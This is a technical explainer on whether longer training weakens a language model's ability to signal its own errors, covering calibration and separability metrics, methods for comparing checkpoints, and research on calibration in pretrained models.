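# Does Longer Training Erode a Language Model's Ability to Signal Its Own Errors?

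## What an error signal is and what longer training means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model might answer Canberra, which is right, or Sydney, which is wrong, and both answers will read equally smoothly. An error signal is anything the model produces or contains that helps distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, such as a low probability on the answer or a different answer when the user asks again.

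Deployers can use such a signal, for instance, to send doubtful answers to a person for review and accept the rest. Developers train models for longer to make them more capable, but accuracy can in principle keep rising while the signal weakens. If a model makes fewer errors but its wrong answers look as confident as its right ones, users have less help in spotting the errors that remain. There is no single answer to whether this happens, partly because "training" covers several quite different procedures and partly because a model has several error signals at once.

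### What "longer" means at each stage

Training begins with pretraining. The network starts from random weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour) and works through an enormous body of text. At every position it assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training procedure then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next would get more probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

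$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t and x_{<t} for everything before it. The logarithm looks like a technicality, but it has consequences for honesty about uncertainty that come up below.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning to train it on prompts paired with good replies, a much smaller dataset than the pretraining text. The objective stays the same, except that the loss includes only the reply tokens.

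Preference training follows imitation. People or another model decide which of two replies is better, and training makes the better kind more likely. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) fits a reward model to these judgments and then optimises the language model against it. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities directly from the judged pairs. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no preference judgments. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

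The Allen Institute for AI publishes unusually full records of its Olmo models, including the length of each training stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their 7-billion-weight model on one pass through a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped the 32-billion-weight version at 5.5 trillion. Fine-tuning then ran for two epochs, or full passes over the training set. DPO ran for one epoch over 150,000 preference pairs for the smaller reasoning model and 200,000 for the larger. Reinforcement learning ran for 1,400 steps on the smaller model and 750 on the larger. After the first release, the team continued the larger model's run for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

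Longer training could mean three things, depending on the stage. In pretraining it means more text, nearly all of it new, though the Olmo mix repeats some of its better documents. In fine-tuning it usually means more passes over the same replies, so the model can start to lower its loss by memorising them. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of models for coding agents, describes three epochs of roughly 40 billion tokens each. In reinforcement learning it means more optimisation against a reward. Prompts can recur there too. One Olmo 3 variant ran for 2,000 steps of 32 prompts drawn from a set of 13,314, so each prompt came up nearly five times on average. But the model wrote new attempts each time, and the run kept pushing it towards whatever the checker accepts.

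Training stages don't always come in the textbook order. The flagship in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion more tokens of curated text. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five separate experts, including one for following instructions and abstaining, merged them into one model, and only afterwards applied a last round of supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1, which popularized reinforcement learning for reasoning, went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this loop as standard for frontier models. A finished model therefore reflects several training procedures at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) likewise cautions that the differences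 between stages in its comparison of public Olmo 2 checkpoints do not isolate the effect of any one training objective.

### Where to look for an error signal

The most direct place is the answer probability, the probability the model assigned to the answer it gave. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens penalises long answers, so researchers often take a geometric mean instead. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines it as

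$$p(\hat{y} \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)$$

for an answer of m tokens. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6 this way, against 0.36 for the plain product. Either number describes a particular string of words. As Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" compete for probability though both are right. They got well-calibrated probabilities from their largest models by listing the options in the prompt and having the model choose a letter.

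Agreement among sampled answers avoids the wording problem. The researcher asks the same question n times with some randomness switched on, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures the share of answers in the largest group. This takes n times as much compute and can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, report that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, consistently gave "The Gangster" as Walter Matthau's first film. The correct answer is "The Kentuckian". Varied answers aren't always a sign of ignorance, either. On a programming test, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked.

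Stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. It is the easiest signal to get and the only one most people ever see. It also depends on how one asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. The numbers barely correlated with the labels (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement) and had almost no correlation with the passes (−0.07). About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet in about a quarter of those cases the same model passed, even though at 90% confidence answering earns 0.7 points on average and passing earns none. Kadavath and colleagues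 used a related measure that depends less on the model's choice of number: they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read off the probability of "True".

The remaining error signals come from inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. Training one requires access to the model's weights and a few hundred or a few thousand answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong. A separately trained detector makes the same kind of prediction but can use much more information. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) combines four families of internal signal from a model whose weights stay fixed, and finds most of the usable information in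 the span of the answer rather than in the question or its context. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a whole copy of the model, with an added output, to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly.

### Calibration and separability

Researchers want a confidence score to have two properties, calibration and separability. A score is calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the answers given confidence p are right. For example, seven in ten of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. A score has separability, which many papers call discrimination, if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Separability depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

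The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin B_m by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero means perfect calibration. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. The two methods can give different results on the same data.

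For separability the standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a graph, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it more simply as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; the AUROC is how often the bet wins. With n₊ right answers scored s⁺ and n₋ wrong ones scored s⁻,

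$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\right)$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero if not. The half credit for ties, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out, makes 0.5 the score of a signal with no information. One catch is that the AUROC can also move because a model has started to get different questions wrong, which complicates any comparison of checkpoints.

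The Brier score mixes both properties. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model reports p. The expected squared error is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which simplifies to (p−q)² + q(1−q). The last term doesn't depend on p, so the loss is smallest when p equals q. A loss or reward that is best when the model reports the true chance is called a proper scoring rule. Some plausible-looking alternatives are not proper, such as the absolute error |p − y|, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When q is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.42 and reporting 100% gives 0.30, so training on this loss would teach the model to overstate its confidence.

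The logarithmic score used in pretraining is also a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving 70% probability to a token that follows 70% of the time. This is a reason to expect decent calibration from pretraining, at least for next tokens in text like the training data. Fine-tuning uses the same rule, but over repeated passes a model can score best by memorising each reply and giving it probability 1. A reward of one point for a correct final answer doesn't include confidence, so nothing in it protects the error signal. This doesn't prove that later stages must damage the signal.

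### Two models with seven right answers out of ten

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 99% to its seven right answers and 90% to its three wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 70% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | about 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | about 0.24 |
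| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, which earns half credit, so its AUROC is 0.5. (The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) omits the half credit and, taken literally, would give A zero.) A's Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. B's right answers contribute 0.7 × 0.01 to its ECE and its wrong ones 0.3 × 0.90, for a total of 0.277. If 90% and 99% fall in the same bin, B's ECE drops to 0.263.

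A is calibrated and has the better ECE and Brier score, but its confidence scores can't be used to find the three errors. B is overconfident, yet flagging every answer it gives below 95% confidence catches all three errors and no correct answers.

Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score, developed for weather forecasts, shows where the score hides this. The score equals reliability (the squared calibration gap) minus resolution (how far the accuracy of the different confidence groups spreads around the overall accuracy) plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the overall accuracy. This gives 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for A and 0.243 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.243 for B. B has the highest resolution possible with seven right answers in ten, but its calibration gap more than cancels the benefit.

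That gap can be repaired. Relabeling B's 99% as 100% and its 90% as 0% reduces both ECE and Brier score to zero. The AUROC stays at 1, because it depends only on order and so doesn't change under any rescaling that strictly preserves order. But the wrong rescaling can make calibration worse. Halving all of B's confidences also preserves their order, yet it raises the ECE to 0.49. Temperature scaling, the most common repair, is close to an order-preserving rescaling with a single number to fit. Rescaling can't repair A in this way, because any function applied to its ten identical confidences of 70% returns ten identical values.

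Real confidence scores behave like this too. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After recalibration, stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among ten samples, 0.037 against 0.070. It achieved this much as Model A does, by staying near the average, and its resolution was half that of agreement (0.032 against 0.064). Agreement also had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, so choosing by ECE alone would have meant choosing the worse signal.

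However, fitting a rescaling requires answers marked right or wrong, and the fit may not carry over to other material. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their detector only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, it ranked questions very well (AUROC 0.93) but had a poor Brier score (0.19). Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training set improved the Brier score to 0.04, while the AUROC rose only to 0.99. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern in a probe moved from trivia to competition mathematics, where the ranking transferred but the probability scale did not.

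### Why one signal can weaken while another survives

Even before further training, a single model's signals can differ widely in how well they identify its errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B a thousand trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, with nearly 98% of the replies at the top of the scale. The spread of probabilities over the first token of the reply gave 0.70. Probes gave between 0.62 and 0.84 depending on where in the network they took their input, so the model held a good deal of information about its own errors that was almost entirely missing from its stated confidence.

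Part of the explanation is that the signals come from different computations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) intervened on the activations from which a model produces the first token of its answer, and stated confidence did not change. It depended instead on activations that appear after the answer is complete. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence and confidence derived from token probabilities are partly independent, and describes both as lossy readings of something richer. This richer information need not include whether the answer is correct. In the same experiments, a probe on the activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the token probabilities.

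If the computations are separate, training can change one without changing another. Answer probability and agreement should tend to move together, since both derive from the distribution over outputs. When reinforcement learning concentrates that distribution on one answer, the answer's probability rises and the samples stop disagreeing, whether the answer is right or wrong. Internal activations are affected less directly. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR and found that a probe for reasoning errors kept a peak AUROC of 0.83 throughout, although activations at the output token had shifted enough to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. This was a mild test, because first-try accuracy had risen by only three percentage points. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examined models that gave the same verdict every time after reinforcement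 learning, and found that a probe fitted beforehand could still tell the cases apart. It also cites a similar result for supervised fine-tuning, which damaged the model's use of "I don't know" while probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

A probe can also look stable through any amount of training because it picks up only the wording of the questions, which often shows how hard they are and which training doesn't change. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In nine of eleven factual-recall settings, the early-layer probe did no better than a classifier that had only the words of the question. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* checks for this with a probe at the network's input layer, before any real computation has taken place. That probe scored 0.498, about chance, so the signal in later layers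 came from the model's computation.

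## How to compare the error signal between two checkpoints

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to run both on the same benchmark questions, compute an AUROC for each, and see whether the later one is lower. But training also changes other things that can lower the AUROC even if users are no worse off. Answers may get longer, which can confuse an automatic grader, and the questions a model learns to answer are not a random sample of the ones it used to get wrong.

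### Running the comparison

The tester should choose the questions before looking at any results, keep them out of the training data, and give both checkpoints the same prompt and sampling settings. For models that reason before they answer, the tester must also decide when to ask for confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that confidence before the reasoning estimates the model's chance of solving the problem, while confidence afterwards concerns the specific answer it gave. A shared prompt can also fail across training stages, because a pretrained model may just continue the text instead of answering. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, therefore measured changes from the end of the first epoch as well as from the original model.

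Temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, should be set to the value that will be used in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to reduce noise. On a true/false test where the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, temperature zero makes every question a certain pass or a certain fail, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Sampling several answers per question works better. In a similar example of Miller's, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

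The automatic grader also needs checking, because its mistakes can distort the error signal. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compared four models over 224,000 factual question-answering trials, and at first found that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Then 1,200 human judgments showed that the grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. After correction, the accuracy of Mistral 7B rose from 43% to 56%, its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and the ranking of models by AUROC was no longer the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. If training changes how wordy a model is, the same fault could distort a comparison between two checkpoints. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) separates grading errors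 that are independent of the confidence score from those that correlate with it, for instance through answer length. Independent errors move the AUROC towards 0.5, while correlated ones can raise or lower it, so it is worth having people mark a sample of answers from each checkpoint.

The next step is to score several signals, because the best one differs between models. On trivia, Taparia and colleagues found that disagreement among repeated samples predicted the errors of Llama 3 8B slightly better than disagreement among paraphrased questions (AUROC 0.731 against 0.705). For Gemma 3 27B, disagreement among paraphrased questions was the better predictor (0.761 against 0.636). A probe needs two tests at the later checkpoint. Refitting it shows whether the information is still there, and running the old probe unchanged shows whether an existing monitor would keep working.

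A comparison should report accuracy, ECE and AUROC together for each signal, using the same bins at both checkpoints. Wide bins can hide miscalibration when most confidence scores are near the top of the scale. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that one image classifier had a calibration gap of only about two points in the bin from 90% to 100% confidence, even though its answers at 90% to 91% confidence were right half the time.

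Sampling and training each use a seed, a number that starts a random process. Sampling again with new seeds shows how much the answers vary for one fixed set of weights. Finding out whether a second run of the same recipe would give the same result requires training again with a new seed, however many samples are drawn from the first run.

For intervals, Miller recommends working with paired differences. If d_i is the difference between the two checkpoints' scores on question i, the standard error of the average difference is

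$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

This is smaller than the unpaired version whenever the checkpoints do badly on the same questions, as two checkpoints from one run nearly always will. The AUROC isn't an average over questions, so it needs a bootstrap. The bootstrap draws n questions at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs on that draw, records the difference, and repeats this a couple of thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Each draw has to keep all the sampled answers to a question together, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, does. Treating related items as independent can make results look far too precise. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller's corrected standard error was three times the naive one.

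A good check is to compare a checkpoint with itself under new sampling seeds, since any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds this null test into its method. Testing many signals on many tasks also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. *Confident in a Confidence Score* made 216 comparisons between the first and final epochs and found 110 declines, two of them statistically significant.

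### Graded outputs and the choice to abstain

AUROC requires every answer to be either right or wrong. Translations and summaries have degrees of quality, and for those researchers use the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. The procedure discards outputs one by one, least confident first, and tracks the average quality of what remains. It then compares the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst output first:

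$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose three translations have quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model is least sure of the middle one and most sure of the best. Discarding the least confident first gives average qualities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.7. The oracle gets 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.75, and random discarding stays at 0.6. The PRR is therefore 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. A score of 1 matches the oracle and 0 matches chance. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) explains that a negative score means the model is more confident in its worse outputs. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops after discarding half the outputs, since few deployers would reject more, so its scores are not comparable with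 those from a full curve.

To decide when a model should abstain, a deployer needs a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of answers the deployer accepts at a given confidence threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau],\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]}$$

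*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of a small image classifier that was wrong about 5% of the time overall but about 0.5% of the time on the 80% of images with the highest confidence scores. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order changes neither the risk-coverage curve nor the AUROC.

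The risk-coverage curves of two models can cross, in which case neither model is better at every coverage. Galil and colleagues compared EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the higher overall accuracy, with a vision transformer. The transformer could exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage below half, while EfficientNet could not reach 95% at any coverage. A deployer who knows the required accuracy or coverage should therefore compare the checkpoints at that point. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage on scientific questions.

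For a single number, the common choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. It has a known defect, which is that an error near the top of the confidence ranking adds to the risk at almost every coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, built a case of 20 predictions in which the AURC improved although accuracy and AUROC both got worse. Their replacement, the AUGRC, is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over coverages. With a for accuracy, it comes to

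$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

so it improves whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays put.

### When learning makes the signal look worse

An early checkpoint gets 60 of 100 questions right, all with high confidence. Of its 40 wrong answers, 30 have low confidence and 10 have high confidence. Each right answer ranks above each low-confidence error and ties with each high-confidence one, so the AUROC is (60 × 30 + ½ × 60 × 10)/(60 × 40) = 0.875.

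Further training teaches the model 25 of the 30 low-confidence items, which it now answers correctly and with high confidence. Nothing else changes. There are now 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, of which 5 have low confidence and 10 have high confidence. The AUROC drops to (85 × 5 + ½ × 85 × 10)/(85 × 15) = 0.667, and the PRR over the full curve also drops, from 0.70 to 0.32.

The later checkpoint is still the better one to deploy. At the earlier checkpoint, accepting only high-confidence answers meant accepting 70 answers with 10 errors, a risk of 14.3%. At the later one, it means accepting 95 with the same number of errors, a risk of 10.5%. The AUGRC improves from 0.110 to 0.054. Training has removed the errors that were easiest to flag, and the AUROC measures only how well confidence flags the ones that remain. That still matters to anyone who has to catch those errors, because low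 confidence used to flag three in four errors and now flags one in three.

A model can also become less accurate while its AUROC rises. Ding and colleagues took an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy on 10,000 test images and considered a copy that also got wrong the 300 images the original had classified correctly with the least confidence. The AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. They concluded that AUROC is a fair comparison only between confidence scores for the same underlying predictions. Galil and colleagues disagree and use AUROC specifically to compare models of different accuracy fairly. Across their 523 image classifiers, accuracy and AUROC had a strong positive correlation in some families of architecture and a strong negative one in others, so higher accuracy doesn't consistently raise or lower AUROC. Ding's example still seems closer to the case of two checkpoints from one run,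 since most answers stay the same and the uncertain ones are plausibly the first to change.

Some researchers would use a formula to correct for skill. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, favours the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that compares how well confidence tracks correctness with how well it would for an ideal observer of equal skill. Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the trivia study but later withdrew the measure. It assumes a choice between two alternatives, and on open-ended questions it comes out near 1 almost automatically.

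A more reliable remedy is to follow the same items across both checkpoints. In the example, 60 items are right both times, 25 go from wrong to right, and 15 are wrong both times. On the 75 items whose correctness didn't change, the AUROC is 0.667 at both checkpoints and the number of confident errors stays at 10, so the signal has not deteriorated. If the model had also become confident about its five remaining low-confidence errors, the count would have risen to 15 and the AUROC on these items would have fallen to 0.5, which would be a real loss of signal.

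In real runs, items also go from right to wrong. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) saved eight checkpoints from each of several runs and found that models had solved up to 25% of a benchmark's questions at some checkpoint but got them wrong at the end. Confidence on these newly wrong items is worth reporting separately, because training introduced these errors. Some changes happen only by chance, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) subtracts the number that guessing would produce on multiple-choice tests. For open questions, taking several samples per item serves a similar purpose.

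The comparison also depends on how "confident" is defined. If training raises every confidence score by ten points, more errors will pass a fixed 90% threshold even though the ranking of answers hasn't changed. Counting errors among a fixed share of answers at each checkpoint, such as the 70% most confident, avoids this problem. In the example, that count falls from 10 to about 7, with ties broken at random.

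A hundred questions would be too few in practice. Every right answer in the example has high confidence, so the AUROC depends only on the share of errors with low confidence. With 15 errors, the 95% interval around 0.667 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79. The number of errors limits precision here, and a model makes fewer errors as it improves. A checkpoint that is right 95% of the time needs about 4,000 questions to yield 200 errors.

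### The base-rate trap

Many papers on error detection report precision and recall instead of AUROC. Recall is the share of errors the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows how precision depends on the mix of cases. In terms of the error rate e, the formula is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot e}{\text{TPR}\cdot e+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-e)}$$

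where TPR is recall and FPR is the share of right answers that set off a false alarm. Take a detector that catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of right answers. Among 1,000 answers of which half are wrong, it flags 400 errors and 50 right answers, a precision of 0.89. If only 5% are wrong, it flags 40 errors and 95 right answers, and precision is 0.30. The detector is exactly as good as before, but the model makes fewer mistakes.

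The area under the precision-recall curve also changes with the error rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, note that a random detector's area equals the share of positive cases, which here is the error rate. Training that cuts errors from 40% to 15% therefore lowers a random detector's area from 0.40 to 0.15. Some papers treat correct answers as the positive class, which makes the same detector appear to improve from 0.60 to 0.85.

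Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, when they compared probes across 18 models with different error rates. They divided each area by the model's error rate, so that a random detector always scores 1. But a perfect detector's score still depends on the error rate, and is 2 when half the answers are wrong and 20 when 5% are. A cleaner option is to measure TPR and FPR at each checkpoint, then use the formula to compute precision for both at the same error rate. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends recalculating precision this way and stating the ratio of cases behind any precision-recall curve.

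Precision-recall plots show how many alarms will be false, and a reviewer's workload depends on that number, which is why Saito and Rehmsmeier preferred them for rare events. But rarity alone is no reason to compare models by the area under the precision-recall curve instead of the AUROC, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They showed that, apart from the base rate, the two areas differ in which ranking mistakes they weight most. Unlike the area under the precision-recall curve, the AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate as long as the distributions of confidence within right answers and within wrong answers stay the same. Training can change both distributions, so avoiding the dependence on the base rate doesn't remove the selection effect.

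The readings below assume changes larger than those in the null test.

| Change from the earlier to the later checkpoint | What it would show |
|---|---|
| ECE rises, AUROC steady | The confidence scale has shifted; recalibration may repair it |
| ECE falls, AUROC drops to near 0.5 | Confidence sits close to average accuracy and no longer picks out errors |
| AUROC falls, but not on unchanged items; confident errors steady | Selection effect: the model has learned the items it used to flag |
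| AUROC falls on unchanged items too; confident errors rise | A real loss of separability |
| AUROC rises, accuracy falls | Possibly just more low-confidence errors; compare risk-coverage curves |
| Precision-recall area falls, AUROC steady, fewer errors | Probably the base rate |
| AUROC of stated confidence falls, refitted probe steady | The information is still inside the model but missing from its replies |

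## Testing the effect of more pretraining on fresh text

More pretraining on fresh text should do less harm to a model's error signals than other ways of training it for longer. The model sees most passages only once, so it has little chance to memorise them, and its loss is a proper scoring rule. But this argument only covers calibration. Researchers have done much less to test whether more pretraining also helps a model rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

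### From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

The scoring rule rewards calibration one token at a time. This would explain why Kadavath and colleagues got good calibration by having models choose an option letter, since the whole answer is then a single token. Most answers are longer and have many possible wordings, and it isn't obvious that the argument applies to them.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended it to whole answers. They measure the model's confidence by how much its sampled replies agree, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They count the model as right if its most common answer matches the reference answer.

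Take all the questions on which a model has confidence c, and let a be the fraction it gets right. Now adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every reply in the largest group by e^τ, then rescaling all the replies so that their probabilities again add up to one. A negative τ makes the model less confident in its favourite answer. The average loss on these questions changes by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

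where the first term comes from the rescaling and the second from the questions on which the favourite answer is right. At τ = 0 the slope of this function is c − a. The function is also convex, so if c equals a then no adjustment lowers the loss, and if they differ then some adjustment does. For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best τ is about −0.44. It brings the confidence down to 60% and cuts the loss by about 0.023 per question.

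Nakkiran and colleagues allow a different τ at each level of confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss, a property they call local loss optimality. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to having this property.

The theorem doesn't cover separability. For Model A in the earlier example, c and a are both 0.7, so no adjustment based on confidence alone would improve its loss. It could lower its loss only by learning which questions it is likely to get wrong, which more pretraining might teach it.

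### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem shows that calibration and local loss optimality go together, but not that pretraining produces models with either property. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to show that, and they have only partial proofs of both.

One step is the assumption that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily have learned. Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues had proposed this in earlier work and proved a weaker result. They showed, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then after minimising the loss over slightly larger networks, those adjustments can't lower the loss any further. Real pretraining doesn't find the true minimum, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. Still, the assumption is fairly modest, since it requires only that no simple correction would improve the model, not that the model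 is the best possible one.

The other step is to show that the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make all "Paris" replies less likely, it has to change the probability of its first token, before it has written any answer. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone how often it will answer Paris. It doesn't have to predict whether Paris is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has access to such predictions at every point in its reply, adding a small circuit would be enough to make the adjustment. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training will produce it.

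They tested the condition directly on Qwen2.5 base models, which have only been pretrained, at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. To each model they added an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, and trained it to predict from a school maths question alone the distribution of the model's final answers. Models whose adapters predicted this distribution better were better calibrated. The test doesn't need anyone to mark the answers, because it compares each model only with itself.

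The condition fails when a model reasons step by step, since it usually can't tell what its final answer will be until it has done the working. On maths problems, base models that reasoned this way were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident. On school maths, the most common answer among the samples was almost always right, though often only a weak plurality of them gave it. The same models were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

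### Results from finished base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1. Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either a word or a full sentence. Post-training could undo this calibration.

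The base models' calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, which is the most relevant result for the effect of longer training. Developers rarely publish full training details, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for model size, data and compute together. If more training damaged calibration, we would expect the more accurate base models to be worse calibrated, and they weren't. But these are different models from different developers, so this is weaker evidence than following one model over time.

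The theory also covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because a model may have learned the popular wrong answer. They also tested only short answers that take a single step, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, points out.

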